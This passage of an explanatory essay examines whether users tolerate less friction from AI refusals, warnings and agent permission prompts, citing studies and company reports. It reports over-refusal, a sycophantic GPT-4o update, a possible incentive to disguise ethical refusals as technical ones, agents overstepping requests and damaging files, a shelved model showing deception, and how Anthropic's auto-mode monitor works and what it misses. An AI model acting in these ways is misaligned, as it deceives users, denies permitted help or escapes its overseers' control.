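| Technical refusal | 16% | 27% | 24% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 31% | 27% |

The jump from 8% to 31% exaggerates the difference, because the AI judges called far fewer ties, which raised win rates for every type of response. If a tie counts as half a win, ethical refusals scored 23 points below ordinary answers with human voters, 10 points below with GPT-4o and 17 points below with Llama 3. The AI judges were still more lenient, and Pasch attributes this to their own safety training. A developer that relies on AI judges will feel less pressure to drop justified refusals, but it may fail to notice that needless ones annoy people.

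The rankings themselves put less pressure on developers than these figures suggest. Ethical refusals made up 2.7% of the responses. Given the 23-point gap between these refusals and ordinary answers, a typical model that replaced all its ethical refusals with ordinary answers would raise its average score by about 0.6 points out of 100, or roughly four points on Chatbot Arena's chess-style rating scale. That could change the order of two closely matched models, but a modest improvement in ordinary answers would raise the score more. Many models now refuse less than 1% of requests, so they have even less to gain from dropping their remaining refusals.

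Votes also create an incentive to disguise refusals. Because technical refusals won twice as often as ethical ones, a model trained on these votes could learn to present ethical refusals as technical ones. This would annoy fewer people, but it would deceive users about why they were refused.

### Do people leave after a refusal?

Losing a customer matters more to a company than losing a vote. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, tested whether refusals drive people away. The test relied on models answering somewhat at random, so that the same prompt can be refused in one conversation and answered in another. In one case, two people sent the chatbot Vicuna an identical request for a violent gangster's speech. Vicuna refused one of them, who stopped there, and answered the other, who continued the conversation.

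Kireyev compared conversations of this kind in two public collections of chat logs, adjusting for the content and riskiness of the prompt. He measured whether the user sent another message after the model's first response. He had enough data for 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven, a refusal lowered the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect.

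A company that skipped these adjustments could badly overestimate how many users leave because of refusals, and might loosen a safeguard to keep people who would have left anyway. For the model Koala, people were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the adjusted difference was 3 points and could have been due to chance. People who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the response, so the unadjusted difference includes departures that the refusals did not cause.

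The study also offers rough evidence over time against the claim that tolerance is falling. A refusal reduced continuation by 17.4 points for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, 13.4 for the November 2023 version and 9.8 for the January 2024 version. If people had been losing patience with refusals, the reduction should have grown. But the versions had different users and refused in different ways, and wording seems to matter. On the November version, short refusals reduced continuation by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6.

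Whether a user sends another message is an imperfect measure of tolerance. Someone who accepts a refusal and closes the window counts the same as someone who leaves in anger, and people who stay may not have accepted the refusal either. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 41% of the messages sent after a refusal were empty, which made the model try again and often produce what it had just refused. Of the rest, 78% repeated or escalated the original request.

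Some users can also take their requests to another model. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) used choices on the same voting site to estimate how refusal policies affect market share. Stricter moderation by companies such as OpenAI let weaker open models compete for risky prompts. Strict companies therefore lose some business, but mostly on risky prompts, which they may be content to lose, and they still hold the larger share of the market.

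### The update that users liked too much

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o with several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

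Before OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the small group of users who had tried the update and liked it. It finished releasing the update on 25 April, began withdrawing it three days later and called the launch "the wrong call". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

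OpenAI's update is the clearest documented case of users' reactions making an assistant more accommodating, but it concerned agreement, not refusals. It also doesn't show that users had become less tolerant, since people tend to like flattery even in a short trial. In one trial, just over half of participants chose the sycophantic chatbot out of three after a brief conversation with each. User feedback also helped lead OpenAI to reverse the update within days. The company then promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when trials with users go well.

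### Taking GPT-4o away

OpenAI gave in faster when users protested the removal of GPT-4o in August 2025. About a day after GPT-5 replaced it, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers could have the old model back. The company soon made GPT-5 warmer too. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies less than 6% of the time, down from 14.5%, so bringing back GPT-4o gave paying users access to a more sycophantic model.

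This episode comes closest to showing a shifted standard, because people had grown used to GPT-4o and objected when its replacement felt colder. But OpenAI had also removed the model without warning, and a fault on launch day made GPT-5 seem less capable than it was. Removing any popular product overnight would probably have caused some of the same anger. The concession was also temporary. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, having said in January that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

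OpenAI yielded less to complaints about a safeguard it added that September. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, had just sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son. OpenAI, which denies responsibility, announced a week later that it would send sensitive conversations to models that handled them more carefully. Users who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that some of their messages were going to another model, and complained that nobody had told them and that the company was treating adults like children. OpenAI explained the system but kept it.

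Many of the complaints could have been justified even if the safeguard was worth having. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a filter caught all of them and wrongly flagged a hypothetical 1% of everyone else, it would correctly flag 150 of every 100,000 users and wrongly flag about 1,000. Most of the people flagged would not have needed the safeguard, and their annoyance would not show whether their tolerance had fallen.

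In October, Altman acknowledged that caution about mental health had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He said OpenAI would relax the restrictions in most cases and allow erotic content for verified adults from December. The company then postponed the erotic content. Altman was promising to loosen safeguards partly because users disliked them, although he also said that new tools had made it safer to do so.

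### From flat refusals to safe partial answers

OpenAI also changed how it trains models to refuse. Until 2025 it mostly taught them to decide whether a request was harmful and then either comply fully or decline. Models could therefore fully help a malicious user who phrased a request innocently, or refuse a well-meaning user whose request looked suspicious. With GPT-5, the company introduced "safe completions," a training method based on the safety of the answer instead of the user's apparent motive.

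The training multiplies an answer's safety score by its helpfulness score to set the reward. With made-up scores between 0 and 1, a dangerous answer might get 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might get 1 and 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous details might get 1 and 0.6, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give the most helpful safe answer it can, and to refuse outright only when no other safe answer would be more helpful.

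Offering partial help instead of refusing probably annoys users less, since Zheng and colleagues found that people minded partial help much less than a flat refusal. It doesn't have to make the model less safe. OpenAI reported that, in its own tests, GPT-5 was more helpful than an earlier model trained to refuse, and its remaining unsafe answers were less severe. But the training method depends on scoring the safety of answers correctly, and an answer that is harmless alone might still help someone who asks for the missing details in separate conversations.

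OpenAI also says that GPT-5 should explain when it can't help fully, whereas the partial answers in the experiment gave no sign that anything was missing. Users may therefore like partial answers less when the model admits they are partial. Pasch found something similar, in that answers with an ethical disclaimer won 27% of the time against ordinary answers, compared with only 4% for ethical refusals.

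### What the companies' rules say about refusing

Both OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models that refusing has downsides. In the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI asks them to assume good intentions and to refuse only when the rules require it. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes excessive caution as a risk just as real as causing harm. Its examples include citing unlikely dangers, lecturing people who did not ask, and assuming bad intent on thin evidence. Both documents also set absolute limits, such as a ban on helping anyone build weapons that could kill large numbers of people, and discourage sycophancy.

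Neither company presents these rules as a response to users who have become harder to please. The rules fit the simpler explanation that earlier models refused too much, for which there was good evidence. Refusing to explain how to kill a frozen computer program is a mistake however patient users are, and so is blocking innocent biology questions, as a filter did when Claude Fable 5 launched.

Politics may also have played a part. Dai and colleagues note that OpenAI announced a new emphasis on "intellectual freedom" in February 2025, shortly after a change of US president. That July, the Trump administration said the federal government would buy only models that were "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". A company that wants government contracts has a reason to refuse fewer political questions even if users don't complain.

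The wording of refusals gives some reason to doubt that developers simply follow users' preferences. Users who vote on responses mark down ethical refusals more than technical ones, yet Li and colleagues found in 2026 that most models still gave ethical reasons for refusing harmful requests. A developer that cared only about votes would have switched to technical reasons by then, since it could do so without answering any more requests.

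### Pressure to refuse more

Laws and the risk of lawsuits often make companies more cautious. In October 2025, California passed a law that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and allows people harmed by violations to sue. Laws that aren't aimed at AI companies may have the same effect. Dai and colleagues point out that GPT-5 began refusing requests for articles about medication abortion around the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who send abortion pills by post, though the timing could be a coincidence.

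Business customers put opposing pressures on developers. Companion apps lose money when users leave after a refusal, so they have reason to want a permissive model. An airline or a bank may worry more about wrong answers, and would often rather have its assistant reply "I don't know." In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had received wrong information about bereavement fares from its chatbot.

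Ordinary users can also face stricter moderation than developers who build products on the same models. *Dual Standards* (2026) used sensitive statements to compare the public websites of ChatGPT and Gemini with their programming interfaces. The websites moderated 18% of responses and were consistently stricter than the interfaces. We might expect the opposite if public complaints determined how much a model refused. Companies may be stricter with the public because their own name is on the website, or because they expect developers to add their own safeguards.

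OpenAI's handling of its Astra models is the strongest recent evidence against a steady decline in safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed the release of the first Astra model in August 2026 because of the model's computer security capabilities. Anthropic had described its own release in June as "deliberately more conservative". OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and held back some larger training runs for longer.

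The product that followed, Astra, came with new friction, and OpenAI accepted in advance that this would annoy paying customers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it, even when the work had nothing to do with security. When an action was flagged, ChatGPT users might have to review it, while tasks running through the API would stop.

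In September, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. The decision had a commercial cost because people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage from training to release, including alignment tests and close monitoring of models the company uses internally.

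The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is only indirect evidence about refusals, because OpenAI objected to what the model did without permission. It does show that a developer will sometimes disappoint customers for the sake of safety, though this was easier because nobody outside the company had come to rely on the model. People had come to rely on GPT-4o, and OpenAI gave it back to them in about a day. If people object more to losing something than to never having had it, developers will find it easier to launch a model with strict safeguards and loosen them later than to tighten them after launch. Tightening is still possible, since OpenAI added rerouting of sensitive chats to a product people already used and kept it when they complained.

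## Do people stop heeding warnings and approval steps?

A warning stops protecting people once they have seen it so often that they no longer read it, even if no user has complained and no developer has loosened the safeguard. This is habituation in the strict sense, a weakening response to a repeated signal. A chatbot that refuses one request a month is unlikely to cause it, but security warnings, hospital alerts and AI agents' requests for permission can appear every day.

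### How attention fades and returns

When people first see a warning, they form a mental model of it. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains that the brain then unconsciously compares each new warning with this model. If the two match, people pay less attention to the warning and rely on what they remember. This habituation is a form of learning, so people partly forget it. After a break, the model is weaker and the same warning gets more attention. Changing how a warning looks also increases attention, because the warning no longer matches the model.

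Attention to warnings can drop almost immediately. A brain-imaging study quoted in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (Schneier, 2015) found a dramatic drop in visual processing the second time people saw a warning.

Vance and colleagues followed the process for longer, scanning the brains of 15 people and tracking their eye movements once a day for five days. Each day, the participants saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the others changed colour, gained a symbol or moved. People's eyes stopped at an average of 9.1 points on a warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight, and it fell more slowly for the warnings that changed.

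People can obey a warning they only glance at, so the researchers also ran a three-week field experiment. Each weekday, 102 students chose three apps to install on their own phones from an app store that the researchers had built but claimed not to run. Before each download, a message listed what the app would be allowed to do. The students had instructions to reject any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as charging their credit card or selling their browsing data, and they had passed a quiz on those permissions.

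Students whose warnings always looked the same and students whose warnings kept changing both began by rejecting 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the first group rejected 55% and the second 76%. They had seen fewer than five warnings a day, so people can become less cautious even without seeing many warnings. The odds of rejecting a risky app roughly doubled when the warning came after at least a day without one, although the statistical evidence for this was borderline.

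Some students may also have stopped obeying because they installed a risky app, nothing bad happened, and they concluded that the warnings were empty. Both groups had this experience, so it can't explain the 21-point gap between them, and that gap is good evidence that attention matters. The experience could explain some of the 11-point fall among students whose warnings kept changing.

Inattention can also spread to warnings people have never seen. In an online experiment, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) found that people who had got used to a frequent, harmless notification paid less attention to a one-time security warning and were less likely to obey it. The effect depended on how similar the two looked, and tiredness did not explain it. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) found a similar effect in two field experiments and a brain-imaging study, and showed that it was weaker for warnings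 that looked or worked differently from notifications.

Inattention to warnings and approval steps, rather than resentment of them, does spill over to prompts that look similar. Someone who clicks through cookie notices may also click through an AI agent's request for permission. But a pharmacist's refusal doesn't look like a pop-up, and the customer can't dismiss it with a click.

### Alerts that doctors override

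If the man with the sinus infection sees a doctor on Monday, her prescribing software may warn her that he is allergic to the antibiotic or takes another drug that reacts badly with it. Doctors dismiss most such alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts.

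Those rates are weak evidence of whether the doctors were paying attention, because many alerts are irrelevant. Reviewers judged from 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate, for instance because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. Alerts with similar override rates can also differ widely in how often overriding them is appropriate. In one of the studies, doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function, but reviewers agreed with 92% of the allergy overrides and only 12% of the kidney ones.

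*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts for 20 drugs and found that only 7.3% were clinically relevant. The researchers had picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so alerts in general are probably relevant more often. The danger is that doctors who see many irrelevant alerts will also dismiss the relevant ones. All five studies in the review that looked for harm linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events.

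People call this problem alert fatigue, a term that covers two processes. Clinicians may receive too many alerts at once to sort the useful from the useless, or they may habituate, responding less to a particular alert as the months pass. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both with records from 112 clinicians in and around New York City.

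They found evidence for the first. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a given reminder with each additional reminder per visit, and they accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. But when the clinics introduced six new reminders, acceptance did not decline over time. Drug alerts couldn't provide a similar test, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the rate had almost no room to fall.

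Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. By contrast, *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* followed 2,361 alerts about painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they process these drugs. Clinicians overrode 40% of the alerts in both 2020 and 2024. Even the busiest year had only 612 alerts, and each concerned a specific fact about the patient, which may be why the override rate was no higher in 2024.

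### When an AI agent asks permission

AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, have brought the same problem to software development. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. In August, its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. The two figures may cover different users and kinds of request, so they are weak evidence of a rise.

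An approval rate of 97% could come from attentive users if nearly every request is harmless, though Anthropic suggests that many users are clicking by reflex. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, a user who rejected every harmful request and approved all the others would have an approval rate of 99.9%.

| Share of harmful requests the user catches | Harmful actions that pass | Overall approval rate |
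|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 99.90% |
| Half | 5 | 99.95% |
| A tenth | 9 | 99.99% |
| None | 10 | 100% |

The user who catches a tenth of harmful actions approves nearly twice as many as the user who catches half, yet their approval rates differ by only 0.04 percentage points. At 100 requests per working day, the first would approve a harmful action about every 11 working days and the second about every 20.

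The agent's error rate matters even more. If a better agent made only 1 harmful request in 10,000, the user who catches a tenth of harmful requests would let through 0.9 per 10,000 requests, fewer than the user who catches half would let through with the worse agent. Paying less attention as agents improve can therefore be reasonable, as long as people check more carefully when a task is riskier than usual.

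To measure how often people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

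So the row for a user who catches a tenth may be closer to reality than the row for one who catches half. But the testers weren't risking their own projects, and people may be more careful when they are. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% figures come from different people. If the testers who clicked fastest got through the most requests, the drop between those figures would overstate how much any one person's attention faded.

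People did much better than Anthropic's testers in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, who were not software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action separately caught about 60% of the seven. The requests described everyday consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, and more than a third deserved a refusal, whereas Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command among dozens of routine ones.

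### Inattention or a different way of watching?

New users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%, according to Anthropic figures reported by Blockchain News. The experienced users may have stopped paying attention, or they may have learned that the agent is usually right and now monitor it differently.

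The second reading has some support. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users, so they had not stopped monitoring it. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic also reports that interventions by its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session over time, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Users who approved 97% of individual actions rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work, so they were evidently reading the plans.

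The rise in interruptions could have happened even if people are checking less overall. Someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by saying no, but someone who has turned off approval requests can only interrupt. Part of the shift towards automatic approval may not reflect a change of attitude, since Anthropic notes that some users may just be adjusting the default setting to suit them.

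Reviews of code written by AI agents show a similar pattern, with the same ambiguity. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' proposed changes to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between people's first tenth of reviews and their last. Approvals of code written by humans fell over a similar period, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

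Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, because reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But reviewers would also write fewer comments if they found fewer faults. The code may have improved, since developers updated the agents during the study, and the researchers didn't measure its quality. Even in their last tenth of reviews, people approved only 42% of the time, so they weren't simply approving everything.

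Users' accounts support the first reading more clearly. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time. The paper warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, because it may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, suggests that both readings are partly right. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. They check the finished code but not always the steps that produced it. A reviewer can find a bug later this way, but may miss a command that deletes data or a file access that exposes a password, because these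 need not leave any trace in the code. Knowing about the danger did not seem to help, since developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than others did.

Some people approve dangerous actions because the request is hard to understand, which more attention might not fix. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that the way users reviewed actions had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the user had approved a request that showed a command but not what it would do to their files. The reports only cover cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

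### What replaced the requests

Developers have responded mainly by making agents ask for permission less often. One method is a sandbox, an isolated space where the agent can act freely because it can't reach anything important. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission requests in Claude Code by 84%, and OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot work in a similar way. The protection depends on setting up the sandbox correctly. Other agents ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step, which makes sense if people read plans more carefully than commands.

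Anthropic went further and handed most approvals to another AI model. In auto mode, a fast check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one decides whether to block them. The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so persuasive explanations can't affect its decision. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user takes over approvals again. Auto mode launched in March 2026 and became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August.

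Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) that Anthropic had shown to its testers, including 800 that the human tester had approved. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding them to the automated check would have raised the total to 943. Auto mode did worse in an earlier test on real cases, where it let through 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped what an employee wanted. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At those rates, about two harmful actions would get through and 40 harmless ones would be blocked in the example with 10,000 requests.

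Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to favour auto mode, because it says business customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes.

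Yan's experiment, which was independent of Anthropic, found no such advantage for automation. Automated review let through roughly 46% of the actions that overstepped the request, slightly more than people did when they judged each action themselves. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, such as never letting the agent delete anything, and let through about 60%. They had set most of their rules to "ask", so they still made most decisions themselves, and they usually approved the action. Yan's participants faced only 18 actions, too few to cause much fatigue, whereas Anthropic was comparing its system with people who might face hundreds.

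Replacing the requests fits part of the fifth step of the chain, in which users' impatience leads a developer to remove an obstacle. But the requests were no longer stopping much, and many users had already switched them off. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions were starting without them. An automated check adds protection for those users, though Anthropic acknowledges that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who had carefully read every request.

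The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. In the warning experiments, attention recovered after a break, which suggests that someone who now sees a request once a week may read it more carefully than someone who sees a hundred a day. But that person may also be out of practice at judging commands. The published studies of auto mode compare it with people who were approving requests all along, so they don't show how well its users handle the few requests they still have to decide.

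## Which friction is worth keeping, and how can people be brought to accept it?

People who tolerate less friction may be right to do so. Someone who gives up on a benefits form after four hours has not necessarily become spoiled. If the form required documents the office already had, patient applicants only let the office keep wasting their time.

Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, who study public administration, sort the burdens officials place on the public into three kinds. People have to find out what a programme offers and whether they qualify (learning costs), fill in forms and attend interviews (compliance costs), and bear the stress and stigma of asking (psychological costs). An assistant's refusal can impose all three on a smaller scale, because the user has to work out what went wrong and reword the request, and may feel accused.

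The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such obstacles "sludge", which *Sludge Audits* (2020) defines as "excessive or unjustified frictions" that take people's time or money, may humiliate them, and can deprive them of important services. Sunstein argues that institutions underestimate the damage, which often falls on the most vulnerable, and should regularly audit their own procedures.

The hard part of opposing unjustified friction is deciding which friction is unjustified. *Sludge and transaction costs* lists several valid reasons for friction, including preventing fraud, protecting privacy and helping people control their impulses. Sunstein accepts such defences in principle but thinks they often fail in practice. Atzori (2025), in *Measuring Administrative Friction*, argues that existing definitions of sludge are too vague to measure it.

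### People with nowhere else to go

Needless refusals do the most harm to people who have no other source of help. *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for advice on health and relationships. Some had no friends who would understand, and others could not afford a professional. One said they would prefer a therapist "in all cases", but the chatbot was free. Another lived in a rural, religious area and expected less bias from a chatbot than from the people nearby. A third had not yet come out when they asked a chatbot how their sexual orientation might change after transitioning.

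The survey doesn't show that LGBTQ+ people rely on chatbots more than others do. Across 15 situations, LGBTQ+ respondents were on average 8.5 percentage points less likely to have used one, but there were only 13 other respondents, so the true difference could be zero. Many preferred friends or professionals, and some rejected AI altogether.

Hobbs and colleagues cite earlier research showing that automated moderation disproportionately flags language about LGBTQ+ identity, though they did not ask about refusals in their own study. A filter with that flaw would block some of the people with the fewest alternatives. They also warn that age checks, which add friction for the sake of safety, make it harder to use online communities anonymously. Someone who has not come out may therefore lose access to advice from both an AI assistant, because of the filter, and online communities, because of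 the age checks.

In the service model, people who see few alternatives accept worse service. So the users hurt most by a needless refusal may be the least likely to complain or switch products, and a developer who counts complaints will miss them. One disabled woman told Tang and colleagues that losing ChatGPT would not fill her social calendar but would leave her "more alone and more sad". Another user, who was thinking about how to use a prayer in a ritual, found the reply "I can't break curses for you" insulting.

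A flat refusal does more harm to people who have nowhere else to go. They still aren't entitled to everything they ask for, but sometimes a better response is available. One respondent to the survey by Hobbs and colleagues had been suicidal and said the chatbot had suggested many ways to seek help.

### A test for friction

To decide whether a safeguard is worth keeping, we need to know what harm it prevents, whom it protects, how much of a burden it is, and whether a less burdensome one would be enough. The first three can go into a rough calculation. Suppose a fraction q of requests would each cause harm H, the safeguard stops a fraction s of those, and it adds a burden c to every request. On average, the safeguard is worth having if q × s × H is greater than c.

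Suppose 1 in 1,000 of an AI agent's requests would do $5,000 of damage, and reading each request takes $1 of the user's time. A user who catches 60% of the harmful requests, about the rate in Yan's experiment, avoids an average of $3 of damage per request, for a net saving of $2. A user who catches 14%, like Anthropic's paid testers, avoids only $0.70, so reading the requests costs more than it saves. A lighter check that cost 10 cents and caught half of the harmful requests would have a net saving of $2.40, more than either user.

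An average hides who pays and who benefits, so the calculation cannot replace the other questions. The table applies the test to four cases.

| Friction | Harm it may prevent | Who bears the cost | Something lighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription rule for antibiotics | Side effects, and resistant bacteria that also harm other people | Patients who need the drug and can't see a doctor soon | Let pharmacists supply it after set checks |
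| Filter that blocks nearly all biology questions | Help with building a biological weapon | Biologists, and people asking about symptoms | A more precise filter |
| Approval of every command an AI agent runs | Deleted files or exposed passwords | Users, in time and attention | A sandbox, with approval only for high-stakes actions |
| Refusal to explain a commonly prescribed hormone treatment | Little, if the answer is accurate | People with nobody else to ask | An answer that says when to see a doctor |

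Lighter versions of two of these safeguards are already widely used. Anthropic has narrowed its biology filter. Since 2024, pharmacists in England have been able to supply antibiotics for some cases of sinusitis without a doctor's prescription. A pharmacist might still refuse antibiotics to the man with the sinus infection, but only after checking whether he needed them.

Another way to lighten friction is to apply it only where needed. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026), a randomised experiment on screens that ask people to accept a privacy policy, found that the more demanding versions took longer and some felt more burdensome. It suggests helping everyone through the policy once, then requiring a second review only from people who have not understood it.

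### Is difficulty good for people?

In *Against frictionless AI*, Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) defend friction even when it prevents no particular harm, arguing that difficulty helps people learn, gives their work meaning and improves their relationships. Students remember material better when they have struggled to retrieve it. In one experiment the paper cites, people wanted as much money for their own mediocre writing as for more polished prose by ChatGPT. Zohar and colleagues also describe loneliness as a signal, like hunger, that drives people to call a friend. An AI companion may make people feel less lonely without replacing the friend they would have called.

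Zohar and colleagues describe the relationship between effort and meaning as an inverted U, in which moderate difficulty helps and too much overwhelms people. They don't say how to tell whether a particular task is past the peak.

Other writers apply the argument to dealing with people. Lena Slachmuijlder, who works on peacebuilding, argues in an essay for the Kroc Institute that AI companions with no needs of their own deprive users of practice in handling conflict. *Social friction vs. cognitive efficiency* compares asking an AI in order to avoid a teacher's criticism with the avoidance that keeps a phobia going. The student feels relieved but never finds out that criticism is bearable. If the same is true of refusals, people who rarely hear "no" might find it more upsetting, but nobody has tested this extension of the clinical theory.

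Zohar and colleagues consider the objection that washing machines remove effort too. They reply that AI differs because it takes over intellectual and creative work, and because it removes useful difficulty along with the tedious kind. The first difference is partly one of degree, since calculators also took over intellectual work. Schools responded by asking pupils to show their working, which didn't require making calculators worse.

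Another reply is that people can choose difficulty for themselves. People run marathons for the challenge, and a student can ask an assistant for hints instead of answers. But the people who would gain most may not choose difficulty. *Drag or Traction* (2026), which observed designers using AI to generate ideas, found that those who trusted AI too much needed friction most but were the least likely to accept it. Other designers enjoyed it, and one compared it to a game. Beginners may also be unable to judge which struggles are worthwhile. In *AI for Me, Not (Yet) for Thee?*, Heiss (2026), a teacher who uses AI tools himself, worries about what they do to learners who don't yet have the expertise to use them well.

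Letting people choose whether to accept friction works well when the friction mainly benefits them. An adult who wants an assistant to write his emails can reasonably accept becoming a worse writer. But he can't waive the rule that antibiotics need a prescription, because misuse can breed resistant bacteria that other people may catch. Friction meant for safety has to be justified by the harm it prevents, since it often teaches little. Struggling with an essay may teach a student to write, but someone refused antibiotics by a pharmacist learns very little unless the reason is explained.

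### Steps that make people think

If a safeguard is worth keeping, people still have to put up with it. The best-known experiment on this tested cognitive forcing functions, which are small obstacles that make people think before they accept advice from AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions and identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its advice and explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice first, click to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

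When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people who faced an extra step. The extra steps raised the rate of finding the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI found it 49% of the time. Over the whole task, including the questions where the AI was right, the extra steps made no clear difference to performance.

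The evidence from Buçinca and colleagues only partly supports their conclusion that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most. Average preference for the designs with an extra step was only slightly lower (3.62 out of 5, against 3.78), and the difference could have been due to chance. The conclusion rests mainly on correlations showing that people who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. That would also happen if trusting people followed its mistakes more often. People did find the extra steps more complex. Those who enjoy thinking hard benefited most from the steps, but they too preferred immediate advice.

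A newer experiment shows a clearer gap between what people like and what helps them. Chen, Lougaris and colleagues (2026), in *When Friction Helps*, had people play Connect Four on a blockchain, where a move can't be undone. In one version, players confirmed each move in a pop-up window, and in the other, moves went through automatically. The 109 players found the automatic version less frustrating and thought they played better with it (5.48 out of 7, against 3.61). But the 39 who played both versions in a balanced order won 9.5% of games without confirmation and 21.2% with it.

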